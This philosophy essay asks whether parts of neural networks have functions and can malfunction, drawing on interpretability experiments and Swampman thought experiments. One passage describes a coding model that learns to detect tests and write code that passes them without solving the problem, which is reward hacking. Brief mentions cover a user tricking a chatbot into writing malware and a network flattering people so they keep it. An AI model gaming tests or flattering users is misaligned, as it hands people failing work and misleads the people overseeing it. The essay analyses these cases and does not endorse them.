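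The best reply is that a component's function depends on the design type it belongs to. *Do ecosystems have functions?* (Krohs and Zimmer 2023) describes a theory in which a plan, or something like one, determines the type, and a part's function is the effect it would have under normal conditions if it followed the plan. A part malfunctions if it deviates so far from its type that it cannot fully perform the function of normal members. *An artifact is to use* (Hughes 2009) similarly defines malfunction as the inability to perform as well as "normal" members of the same type. If a stapler leaves the factory with a bent spring and has never stapled anything, the spring still has the function of pushing staples forward, because it belongs to a type whose members do that.

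Krohs and Zimmer hold that when a maker follows a sequence of steps without any plan of the result, as in some ways of making baskets, the sequence fixes the type. This account suits neural networks, because engineers specify the training procedure but not the parts it produces.

The reply works well for a model that thousands of people download. If one download is corrupted, so that an attention head has never worked on that machine, the same head in the other downloads shows what it should do. The reply works less well for networks that engineers train separately. Training two networks by the same procedure from different random starting weights usually produces units that don't match one to one, so the twelfth unit in a layer might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in the other. There is therefore no normal effect of a twelfth unit. One could instead sort components by what they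 do, as researchers do with induction heads, but a head that has never continued a sequence would not qualify as an induction head.

A defender of deployment functions should probably accept that some components have none. A unit that has never helped anyone do anything, and that has no working counterpart elsewhere, seems more like spare material than a broken part. So possibly none of the trained components malfunctions in the speech network whose training failed, although the network itself does, since its engineers designed it to translate. Similarly, in the factorial program that Floridi and colleagues discuss, each instruction works and only the design is wrong.

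Type-fixation explains malfunction better when an item is a flawed copy of a good design than when the design itself is bad. The failed can opener may match its inventor's plan exactly, so it doesn't deviate from its type. Counting it as malfunctioning still requires an appeal to what the inventor wanted it to do.

### Conflicting purposes

The first step of the definition covers designing, deploying *or* using a system, so a system has every function that any designer, deployer or user gives it, even if their purposes conflict. For example, a shop might deploy a chatbot to persuade customers to keep faulty goods, while customers use it to find out how to return them. A component that responds to valid claims and makes the chatbot more likely to explain the refund policy helps the customers but frustrates the shop. If that component stops working, the customers lose something useful, though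 the shop may welcome the change.

The best reply is probably that a component has its function relative to a purpose. A component can then, without contradiction, malfunction relative to what the customers want but not relative to what the shop wants, just as one chess move can be good for White and bad for Black. But on this view, calling something a malfunction no longer settles whether anyone should repair it. Deciding that requires a way of ranking the purposes, which is part of the question of which standard of correct performance applies.

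Some philosophers think certain purposes matter more than others in deciding what an artefact is for. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that flatirons would not become doorstops even if people used them all to hold doors open. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks users' concept of an artefact seems decisive once nobody uses that type of artefact for its maker's purpose any more. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the view that functions depend on the maker's intentions "fatally flawed". Beth Preston distinguishes the proper function of plates, which is to hold food and comes from a history of reproduction, from their function as saucers under potted plants. Krohs and Zimmer suggest that a user who adopts a rational plan for using a stapler as a paperweight has in effect redesigned it.

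This view does not clearly exclude hostile users. Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious software may have a well-tested plan and share it with others, which meets much of what Houkes and Vermaas require. By the two-step definition, a component that lets the trick succeed has the function of letting it succeed, relative to that use. Refusing to count such uses because they are wrong would make functions depend on moral judgements, which most philosophers in this debate want to avoid. It seems better to accept that the component has this function and add that nobody other than such users has any reason to preserve it.

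Components also gain and lose relative functions as people's plans change. If a company stops using a model for arithmetic and uses it only to write poems, a faulty arithmetic component no longer malfunctions relative to anything the company wants. Many people would accept this, just as they would accept that a stapler now used only as a paperweight doesn't need its spring repaired, although changing a network's use may seem too easy a way to fix it.

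### Helpful accidents

If a storage fault corrupts a weight and the new value happens to correct a test answer, the two-step definition, unlike the selection-based view, seems to give that weight a function. The weight makes the right answer more probable, which helps the network answer questions correctly, and people use the network to answer questions.

A defender of this view can't exclude the weight on the ground that nobody knows of its benefit, because the Romans didn't know about the plates either. They could require a component to contribute regularly, which would exclude a weight that corrects only one answer. But a fault might happen to improve thousands of answers, and it would then meet that requirement.

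Type-fixation is more helpful here. The corrupted weight deviates from the model that the developers released, so its effect is not one that the type has under normal conditions. If the developers notice the improvement, keep the weight and release a new version, the weight becomes part of the new type and then seems to have a function. However, the developers kept it because of its effect, which is what a selection-based function requires. The two views therefore give the same result for the new version, and the design-based view's result depends partly on why the weight was kept.

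Some side effects are features of the type from the beginning. Suppose every copy of a chatbot tends to apologise more when it is about to give a wrong answer. Nobody planned this, but careful users treat an apology as a warning and check the answer. The apologies are like the heart sounds that help a doctor, except that a chatbot is meant to serve its users, whereas a heart isn't there to serve doctors. A defender of the view can therefore accept that the components that produce the apologies have a function relative to the careful users' plan, and deny that they have one for users who ignore the warnings.

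### Whether interpretability has ahistorical concerns

Selection-based functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, so the case for preferring deployment functions is that they are more relevant to what researchers want to explain. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, interpretability researchers ascribe representations to models to predict failures, reduce faulty behaviour and build models that serve people better. The paper cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* for these aims and calls the concerns behind them "largely ahistorical". On this view, researchers typically want to know how components contribute to the tasks people now use a model for, even if training stabilised those components for something else.

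This view fits much of what researchers do, since experiments that switch off components need only the finished weights. It also fits what users care about. A user who wanted the facts but got a misconception that the raters shared still has a wrong answer, even if every component is doing what training strengthened it to do.

But these aims also involve history. Someone who knows that boats and water appeared together in the training pictures can predict the network's mistakes about empty lakes and prevent them in the next version. Biderman and colleagues' case for studying how behaviours develop depends on benefits of this kind.

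The author could accept all this and reply that history is only evidence. An engineer may study a bridge's repair records to predict where it will crack, although the records don't determine what the bridge is supposed to do. This is a good reply, but a defender of selection-based functions can also distinguish what researchers study from what determines a function. Physiologists study hearts without tracing their evolution, but the functions of hearts may still depend on it. Krohs and Zimmer count this practice as a difficulty for the selected-effects theory, since the theory leaves physiologists' claims about functions tentative until someone shows that selection favoured the effect. Still, researchers' methods don't settle where functions come from.

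Researchers' assumptions don't settle the question either. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *P1 Programs*, which describes work on functions and representations in AI, notes that most technical approaches assume that networks learn representations of features relevant to their task, but that there is no consensus on how to determine what those representations represent. "Task" could mean the training objective or the present use, and the difference matters little in practice as long as the two agree.

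A component's selection-based function can differ sharply from its deployment function. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model develops a component that responds to signs of a test by making the model write code that passes without solving the problem. This component performs its selection-based function very well, but it has no deployment function relative to users' purposes because it contributes nothing to what they want. To explain why the users' programs fail, it makes sense to start with what the users need and ask which components hinder it.

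Röhl and Jansen list explaining why a component exists among the proposed requirements for a theory of functions. Present use cannot explain why this component exists, because it formed before anyone used the model. A developer who knows only that the component is harmful, and not why it formed, can disable it, but the next training run may produce another.

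## The view that present organisation is enough

People who study a network often have little more than its final weights. They may not know how its developers trained it or what its users want from it, but they can run it, change its parts and see what happens. On the view that functions depend on present organisation, this is enough to identify the network's functions.

Cummins (1975) gave this view its classic form in *Functional Analysis*. He thinks that what a part does explains the behaviour of the system that contains it. He rejects the idea behind Wright's account, that what a natural part does can also explain why it is there. The heart's pumping, for example, explains circulation but not why animals have hearts. In one of his examples, a stone fragment fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and the local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. The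 stone's function is to cast a shadow, but it is there because the building collapsed.

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, quotes Cummins's full definition. For a network, it comes to this. A component C has the causal role of doing F in a system S, relative to an explanation A of how S can do G, if:

1. C can do F in S;
2. A adequately explains how S can do G;
3. A does so partly by citing C's ability to do F.

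The picture network trained on boats and water has a unit that responds to water. The unit's role is to signal water, both relative to an explanation of how the network detects boats and relative to an explanation of how it misclassifies an empty lake as a boat. The definition gives no way to tell whether the unit is supposed to help with the detection or the error.

Nearly every part of a system has some effect, so the definition could count too many things as functions. Cummins adds that an explanation is interesting only if the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in type, and if the parts have a complex organisation. Craver finds this vague and compares the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Any spoonful of gin can replace any other, and stirring the gin doesn't change its volume, but a kidney can't replace a heart. Networks are more like the circulatory system.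 Swapping two units in a layer has no effect if each keeps its connections, but swapping only their outgoing weights usually changes the network's output.

### How researchers find a causal role

As Williams and colleagues note, researchers often infer a component's role by intervening on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends describing both what activates a component and what follows from its activity. The simplest way to find what activates it is to collect the inputs to which it responds most strongly, but this can mislead. In one study of BERT, people interpreted the same direction in activation space very differently depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

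An intervention starts with a behaviour and a way to measure it. For example, a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. A convenient measure is the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". In this invented example, the margin is 3.0.

The researcher then switches off an attention head by setting its output to zero, which is one form of ablation. If the margin falls to 1.2, switching off the head has reduced it by 1.8. Zero may be an unusual output for this head and disrupt the network for unrelated reasons, so many researchers substitute the head's average output instead.

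A loss of 1.8 shows that the head matters, but not what it does. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many studies stop here and treat finding a component as explaining it.

Patching provides more information. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and John should receive it, and copies the head's output from that run into the first. If the margin falls from 3.0 to −0.4, the head carries information that differs between the two sentences, presumably about who receives the drink. Patching would not reveal a component that only makes the model more likely to predict a name of some kind, because both sentences require one.

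Rival descriptions still need testing. The head might favour the name that appears only once or the name that comes first, and in the original sentence both are "Mary". If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and John still gives the drink, "Mary" is the name that appears only once, but "John" comes first. A head that favours "Mary" here too is not favouring the first name. But it could be favouring whichever name was not mentioned last, since that is "Mary" in both sentences.

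*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out a stricter standard. The researcher writes the proposed computation as a small model and says which parts of the network correspond to each step. The paper's example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One step checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if the two checks agree. Two units in the network carry out the first check. Both stay at 0 if the inputs match, and one switches on if they don't.

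For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the checks give different results and the output is 0. The researcher then gives the two units the activity they would have for the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, and leaves everything else alone. Neither check should now find a match, so the checks give the same result and the output should change to 1. If the network behaves as predicted under all such replacements, this is good evidence that it implements the proposed computation.

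### Several descriptions can pass

More than one description of a network can pass even strict tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many circuits that perfectly account for the same network's behaviour, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. The tests therefore did not determine where the computation happened or what it was. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on this result and argues that evidence about circuits often changes when researchers make different but equally defensible analytic choices.

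Neuroscientists have a similar problem. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers identified the cells that were active while mice explored one place, and reactivated those cells while the mice learned to fear another. When the mice returned to the first place, where nothing bad had happened to them, they froze. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of that place. Mace counts at least six roles that fit the results. For example, the cells might store the whole memory, store part of it, or index a memory stored in the cortex. The cells can't both store the memory and merely index it, but the results are consistent with either role.

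Mace traces this partly to a lack of control, since neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain circuit fixed while they change one part. Interpretability researchers can, because they can read and set every activation in a network. Her other explanation applies to both fields. An experiment can only eliminate candidates that someone has thought of, and researchers choose those candidates partly according to their interests and earlier work, even when they have complete access to a network.

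### When other components compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look useless. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has three attention heads that help it write the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the original margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one alone.

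McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this kind of compensation after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same compensation in several models, though it was noisy and incomplete.

The compensating heads are hard to find in an intact network, because a backup that does nothing until other heads fail looks just like a head that never does anything. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate twice, with the three main heads in place and without them, and look for candidates whose effect grows when the main heads are missing. Given one of the eight backups and one other head at random, their method ranks the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about two thirds of the time for the best method they tried that uses only the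 intact network.

Redundancy is more of a problem for ablation than for Cummins's theory. Cummins points out that his left kidney has the function of removing waste even though his right one would be enough. Ablation tests whether a system can do without a part, but the correct explanation of how the system works can include parts it could do without.

Calling a component a "backup" suggests that it notices a loss and steps in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is usually an illusion. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units carried about half of the signal for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied this signal gradually instead of simply deleting it. They then measured how much other components, further along in the network, contributed to the verdict. Each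 contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is a fixed number that measures how strongly the component responds to it. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact network and +1 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, opposing the signal in proportion to its strength, but someone who compares only these two cases sees it change from hindering the verdict to helping it.

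Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of the 68 opposed it. After fitting the lines at three strengths, they predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. They chose components connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. Many supposed backups seem to be components that oppose the signal, and that oppose it less after ablation.

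Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that such brakes help explain a large difference between small and large models. They compared models from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data. In each model, they removed enough name-retrieving heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution to the margin. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the margin rose slightly. In the largest, with 12 billion weights, the margin fell by about 0.38 logits.

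The smallest model has heads that normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin, so they can offset much of a loss by subtracting less when the signal weakens. The corresponding heads in the largest model subtract only about 0.2. A researcher who judged the damaged heads by the final margin alone would call them unimportant in the small model and important in the large one, although both models had lost the same direct contribution.

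### Malfunction without history or intentions

Under Cummins's first condition, a component has a causal role only if it can fill that role. A component can therefore fail occasionally and still have its role. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, distinguishes a brain part's competence to do something from its performance on a given occasion. An area that signals motion keeps that competence while the animal looks at a still picture, and can keep it despite some outright failures.

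Permanent damage is harder to explain on this view, because a head that can never favour the right name has lost the competence too. Barack lists evolution, development, learning and control as sources of norms for brain parts. The first three are historical. Control, in which the brain assembles parts for the task at hand, might not be historical, but it needs something to do the assembling. Several philosophers have tried to explain permanent malfunction without relying on a history of selection.

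Christopher Boorse defines a part's function statistically, as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a reference class, such as members of a species of the same sex and age. On his theory, a part malfunctions if it performs well below what is typical for the class.

A single network has no obvious reference class. Its exact copies share all its defects, so comparing it with them would make every defect normal. Separately trained networks are also unsuitable, because their units don't usually match one to one. The other attention heads in the same network are a poor comparison for any one head because they have different jobs, and a heart isn't defective for pumping more than the average organ. Even with a suitable class, statistics would only identify unusual performance. Calling a low value a failure would still require something to replace survival and reproduction.

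John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter hold that a trait has a function if it gives the creature a disposition that aids its future survival in its natural habitat, even if the trait never helped an ancestor. A network doesn't feed itself or escape predators, but people keep and copy networks they like. On the nearest equivalent of this theory, a component would have the function of doing whatever makes people likely to keep the network, which might include flattering them.

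It is also unclear what a network's natural habitat would be. Defining it by the kind of data the network trained on relies on history, while defining it by the setting in which people now use the network relies on use. A component that has permanently lost the relevant disposition also seems to have lost its function, so the original problem of explaining malfunction returns.

According to Bence Nanay's theory, as reported by Hundertmark (2023) in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, which is roughly its success in passing on genes, including through relatives. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would contribute to fitness. The theory does not require a population of similar hearts for comparison.

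For a network, accuracy might take the place of fitness. Consider a boat classifier that gets 90 pictures out of 100 right and contains a unit that never switches on. If the unit responded to canoes, the network would get three more pictures right. If it responded to red sails, the network would get four more right. Under the theory, the unit seems to have both functions and countless others, and so to malfunction in countless ways at once.

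Nanay replies to a similar criticism by saying that our explanatory interests help determine which of these claims are true. Hundertmark thinks this fits badly with using functions to explain minds, since having interests already requires a mind. That circularity is less worrying for networks, because the interests could belong to the researchers. But then the standard depends on the researchers' interests as well as on the network's present organisation.

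Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini hold that a part has a function if parts of its type make a stable contribution to a goal of an organism, such as survival. On their account, an artefact gets its functions from the goals of the organisms that use it, so a network's functions would be close to deployment functions. To argue that a network can malfunction regardless of its users' goals, one would have to show that it has goals of its own.

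Hundertmark describes a theory by Timothy Schroeder that might supply functions. Schroeder holds that things get functions from regulation. A regulating system carries information about whether it has reached a goal state, feeds the results of its activity back into itself, and acts to reduce any difference from the goal. The body regulates its temperature this way.

Training resembles regulation, but it has ended by the time anyone uses a network with fixed weights. Compensation after ablation doesn't seem to restore the margin to the right value, as regulation would. In Pythia's smallest model, the margin ended up above its old value, and Ahmad and colleagues could account for most of the responses they studied with fixed coefficients. Within a single pass through such a network, activity only moves forward, so the final margin can't feed back to correct an earlier component. A model that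 runs its own program and rewrites it after an error does have a feedback loop, but the loop regulates the program rather than the model's attention heads.

### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark argues that theories of representation that don't appeal to history face a general dilemma. He discusses Schroeder's and Nanay's theories in detail. Both require some part of the brain to have a disposition, such as the disposition to correct a representation that doesn't match the world. Whether a part has this disposition depends on which conditions count as relevant.

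One option is to judge whether a system has the disposition by the actual condition of the body and its surroundings. A blindfolded person's visual system would then lack the disposition to correct its representations to match the room. On Schroeder's theory, the person's visual states would therefore represent nothing, which makes content far too easy to lose.

The other option is to count what a system would do under standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve under standard conditions, which don't include the film. Similarly, the visual system would correct its representations if the eyes were uncovered and healthy and the room were lit. Hundertmark says the standard conditions are those in which everything works as designed. He thinks design in biology depends on past selection, so a theory that takes this option depends on history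 after all.

The same choice arises for the image network that mistakes cows at night for horses. If the present conditions are the ones that count, pointing the network's camera at a dark field changes what its horse pattern represents. If the standard conditions are well-lit photographs, there must be a reason to prefer them to dark ones. The obvious reasons are that the network trained on well-lit photographs or that people want to use it on them.

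Someone could instead define standard conditions as those the network currently encounters most often. This definition doesn't rely on training or intentions, but if a network were installed in a barn that is usually dark, darkness would be its standard condition, and its mistakes about cows might no longer count as mistakes. Hundertmark suggests escaping the dilemma by letting functions depend on what *types* of part do, as Piccinini does. He notes that this requires a satisfactory way of sorting parts into types, which is especially difficult for a single network.

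### Hammers, jigsaws and driftwood

In an online discussion, three people interested in AI safety looked for a more direct answer. One of them thought evolution was irrelevant because it explains how hearts came to have a function, while he wanted to know what about a heart's present state makes pumping its function.

One participant thought that a hammer has the function of driving nails because of facts about the hammer itself, and that it has always had the function of holding doors open too. Another thought that both functions depend on what people intend. The first position would give a hammer many other functions, such as cracking nuts and weighing down paper, since it does these fairly well. It also gives no obvious reason to call a hammer faulty when it does one of these things badly.

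A jigsaw puzzle seems more promising. Even aliens who knew nothing about puzzles would probably notice that the pieces fit together. But people design jigsaws, so the participants imagined someone who spends decades collecting driftwood until the pieces form a sphere with almost no gaps. They then considered the same pile without a collector and asked whether those pieces would also be supposed to fit together.

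One participant proposed a test based on how briefly a thing can be described. A pile of driftwood can be described by listing the shape of every piece, but it may be much shorter to say "choose pieces that leave the least empty space" and then add whatever details this leaves open. If the shortest description has the form "make this quantity as large as possible, within these limits", the object is well modelled as something optimised for that quantity. The result depends on how the pile is arranged now, regardless of who or what assembled it. As the pieces drift apart, the second description saves less length.

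The participants applied the same idea to a network that plays Go. Its weights look random, but describing its layers and training objective would shorten the message needed to specify the weights.

Unlike Cummins's definition, this proposal allows for a kind of malfunction. If one piece of driftwood has a broken corner, the shortest description of the pile might be "the pieces fit together, except for this one". The pattern remains despite the exception, so the pile can still have the purpose of fitting together while one piece fails to fit.

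This view is difficult to apply to networks for two reasons. First, a description of a whole Go network doesn't establish what any particular unit is for, and two short descriptions may divide the network into different parts. Second, as came up in the discussion, even if a thing can be well modelled as the result of optimisation, it doesn't follow that the thing is supposed to do anything. One participant answered that things which serve what we care about are supposed to go on doing so. This answer supplies a norm, but the norm comes from what we care about.

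The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts a conclusion of this kind for hearts as well as hammers. He thinks there is no deep fact about what anything is for, and that we describe things as having purposes because this helps us predict them. Some of these descriptions work much better than others. When the ancestors of birds began to glide with limbs that had done something else, "these limbs are for gliding" became a more useful description, but there was no precise moment at which the limbs acquired that function.

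### Causal roles and interests

Dennett's position suggests a deflationary account of networks, on which components have causal roles that researchers can discover by experiment, but malfunction only relative to our interests. For example, a disabled attention head no longer raises the probability of the right name. If we wanted it to do so, we can call this a malfunction, but there is no further fact about whether we are right.

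On this view, a researcher's interests determine which behaviour to explain, but whether a given head contributes to that behaviour is a factual question, and the researcher may get the answer wrong. Craver holds a related view about functions in general, that ascribing them depends on a perspective. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept that the division of a mechanism into levels depends on a perspective. That may not be much of a problem for networks, if there is no single correct way to divide them up.

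The deflationary account needs no records of training and treats all networks alike, however people made them. It also seems to leave engineers with everything they need. They can say that the merged Qwen network solves far fewer mathematics problems than its parents, trace the loss to particular components and try to reverse it. Calling the network "broken" adds only that they wanted it to solve the problems.

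The main objection to this view concerns misrepresentation. If a pattern of activation misrepresents a cow as a horse only relative to our interests, there is no independent fact about whether the network has made a mistake. Many people will accept this for an image classifier, which exists to sort pictures for us. It is harder to accept for brains, since a toad that snaps at a pellet seems to have made a mistake regardless of anyone's interests.

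A deflationist could follow Dennett and say the same about toads, or could allow that brains have normative functions that networks lack. Millikan (2021) finds both Cummins's notion of function and her own, which depends on selection, useful in biology, and sees no need to choose a single correct one. Someone could agree with her and still hold that finished networks have only causal roles, but would then have to explain why selection by training doesn't give networks functions in her sense.

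## Whether a function needs a history: copied, coincidental and hand-built networks

Two networks can have identical weights but different histories. No experiment on the finished networks could tell them apart, so if the parts of one have functions that the parts of the other lack, the difference must come from their histories or from what people do with them.

Philosophers usually approach this question through a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his molecule-for-molecule duplicate. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman could recognise anyone or mean anything by his words, because Swampman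 had never met Davidson's friends or learned to speak. Millikan had described a similar accident in 1984 and also concluded that the double would have no beliefs. She explains in *On Swampkinds* that Davidson was concerned about the double's missing personal past, while she was more concerned about its missing evolutionary past.

### A coincidental duplicate

In the network version, a program fills a file with random numbers, and by coincidence every number matches the corresponding weight of a trained language model. If the model has seven billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is 1 in 2 to the power of 112 billion, a number with about 34 billion digits. Nobody had the trained model in mind or chose the file for its contents. Yet the resulting network answers every question just as the trained model would.

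Suppose the trained model has an induction head, which training strengthened because it continues repeated sequences. The random file contains a head with the same weights, which also continues repeated sequences. On the selection-based view, this second head has no function, because nothing kept or strengthened it for doing so. If a disk error stops this head from continuing sequences, the network will give worse answers, but on this view no component will have malfunctioned.

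On the view that functions come from design and use, the head has no function while the file is unread. If a company finds the file and runs it as a chatbot, the head acquires a deployment function, because it contributes to what the company uses the network to do. On the view that present organisation is enough, the two heads never differ in function, because they have the same causal role. Any norm that depends only on how a network's parts are organised now must apply to both heads or to neither.

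*Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a defence of the selection-based approach to representation, recalls a simpler case from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A whirlwind assembles a car identical to Dretske's Toyota Tercel. According to Dretske, the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't represent the fuel level, because the gauge doesn't have the function of indicating it. This seems right while the car stands in a field, but less convincing once somebody drives it and relies on the gauge, although that may only be because the driver has given the gauge a function.

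The philosopher Rosa Cao describes a proposal that a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do now, which depends on the present environment. If an engineer began training both networks on the same data with the same objective, the gradient would push matching weights in exactly the same way, so their components would immediately have the same functions. But one can calculate a gradient for any objective, including getting every answer wrong. Until somebody adopts an objective, the proposal gives no reason to prefer one function over another.

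### Why the intuition may not refute the theory

Many people find it obvious that Swampman has beliefs and a working heart. Millikan first asks whether the disagreement is only about words. She recalls William James's story of campers who argued over whether one of them had "gone around" a squirrel that kept facing him from the far side of a tree. He had been north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. The two senses of "going around" usually coincide, and ordinary usage doesn't settle what to say when they don't. History and present abilities also usually go together, so perhaps we could simply choose which of them to call "function".

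Millikan defines a real kind as a group whose members support reliable generalisations for a good reason, not by accident. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs' genes are copied from common ancestors and selection has kept the species fairly stable. Davidson belongs to one real kind with Swampman, because they have the same inner structure, and to another with his readers, because they share a history. Swampman has neither in common with those readers, and no science of human beings covers him. Millikan concludes that his organs work neither properly nor improperly "except relative to an observer's interests", and that if his brain is good for making soup, that is as much its function as thinking is.

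Separately trained language models often have induction heads because similar training on similar text tends to produce them. The random file has one only because its weights happen to match those of a trained model. Training therefore explains a similarity that would otherwise be a coincidence. It is less clear that training is part of what a function is, because researchers also generalise about mechanisms, and an account of how induction heads find the earlier item in a sequence applies equally to the random file.

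According to Millikan, Neander replies that philosophers should not tamper with biologists' definition of a species, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*. This reply is hard to apply to networks, because interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of function that settles whether a history is required.

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, compares teleosemantics with the claim that water is H2O. That claim concerns the liquid we actually drink, so we don't refute it by imagining a world in which some other liquid, XYZ, is clear, tasteless and drinkable. Similarly, he takes teleosemantics to claim that states with a history of selection play the role of beliefs and desires in the actual world, so imaginary creatures in which something else plays that role don't refute it.

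Papineau gives the same reply to a case about a part rather than a whole person. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine surgeons who replace a damaged part of a brain with a silicon implant. One night a perfect replica of the implant forms in the laboratory by chance, and the surgeons use it by mistake. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think it would be absurd for the patient to complain about the replica's lack of history if it restored all the missing beliefs. Papineau agrees, saying that patients care about the role a state plays rather than what fills that role. Users of the random file would presumably feel the same. This reply protects his theory, but in giving it he concedes that much of what we want from a part has nothing to do with its past.

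The philosopher Peter Schulte objects to the comparison with water. Being H2O makes something water because it explains the properties by which we recognise water. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that doesn't make it water. What a mental state can do now is explained by its present structure, which Swampman shares, and not by a history of selection. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, answers that a shared history can unify a natural kind. But he accepts that history might not add much to our understanding of how representation works today.

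### Coincidences that really happen

Papineau's comparison depends on Swampman being imaginary. He accepts that many actual cases would refute the theory, though a few could be dismissed for the sake of simplicity. Actual cases are easy to produce with small networks. The "and" unit from the first section has two weights of 1. If a computer allows each weight only sixteen values, there are 256 possible pairs. If thirty students each start training such a unit fifty times from random weights, about six of the 1,500 starts will already match the finished unit. Before its first update, each of those six units computes "and" perfectly but has no function on the selection-based view.

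This is probably not much of a threat. Hardly anyone would insist that a unit with random weights was *supposed* to compute "and", even when it does. The intuition about Swampman seems to depend on how much he can do, and perhaps on our sympathy for him. The example requires that nobody picks out the six units because they work. Generating random units and keeping the first that computes "and" is a form of selection, because the unit is kept for its effect.

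Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, finds actual cases in evolution. Representation must have begun somewhere, so suppose a random mutation gives one creature an inner state that responds to something important nearby and causes useful behaviour. Her offspring inherit the state because it helped her survive. She and her offspring behave alike, but on the selection-based theory only the offspring have a representation.

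The same thing can happen in training, where a unit with random weights may raise the boat score slightly at the start but acquire the function of doing so only over later updates. This seems acceptable, at least for functions, because a lucky effect can become a function once it is part of the reason the component is still there.

### What use can add

On Shea's theory, a duplicate lacks functions for less time. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman has no settled representational content, but thinks Swampman acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. They suggest this makes the theory more suitable for AI systems than one that depends only on evolution.

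The random file is a harder case than Swampman. Swampman's brain starts learning at once, whereas a network with fixed weights doesn't learn from the questions people ask it. The file also can't gain functions by surviving, because Shea reserves functions of that kind for organisms. A year of conversations would therefore give the file no stabilised functions unless someone trained it further. Its owners could give it another kind of history by deleting thousands of useless random files and keeping this one because it answers questions. By Garson and Papineau's standard, the file would then have persisted because of one of its effects, while its competitors did not.

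### Swampman as an experiment

Richmond's *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (2025) defends a different use of the story. He agrees that Swampman isn't a counterexample, since one would first have to show that Swampman's states belong to the scientific kind *representation*. He instead uses the story to find out what scientific explanations depend on. His method resembles ablation, in that he takes a feature away and checks whether the explanation still works.

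Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either laboratory which of them it has received. The laboratories would presumably produce equally good models of how their subjects remember things and find their way around. If so, explanations that appeal to representations don't depend on a history of selection. Richmond adds that if representation should be defined by its role in science, the definition should leave history out.

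The laboratory with Swampman may succeed only because it relies on what scientists already know about humans who evolved. Richmond recognises a risk of this kind, since an ablated brain may also compensate for what it has lost. The worry is weaker for networks, because two teams that received the trained model and the random file would perform the same arithmetic on the same numbers and get identical results from every ablation and patch. If the second team learned halfway through where its file came from, it could continue without changing anything.

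Richmond limits his conclusion to explanations of capacities, and accepts that history matters when scientists explain how a brain came to be organised as it is. His argument is also less informative about malfunction, because the two teams' experiments would show what a head does but not what it is supposed to do.

### Ordinary copies

On Millikan's account, roughly, one thing reproduces another in some respect if the original caused the resemblance, so that a difference in the original would have led to the same difference in the copy. A downloaded network meets this condition. If training had left one weight at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the download would also contain 0.3, while a randomly generated file that happened to match the original would still contain 0.8.

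Like a heart, the copied induction head therefore belongs to a family whose earlier members did something useful, and it inherits their function. Garson and Papineau showed that learning can create functions without reproduction, and the original head gets its function this way, by persisting through training. A copy's function, however, seems to depend on reproduction. One could instead compare a network to a novel, which is a single work however many copies people print, so that all the downloads would share one head with one history.

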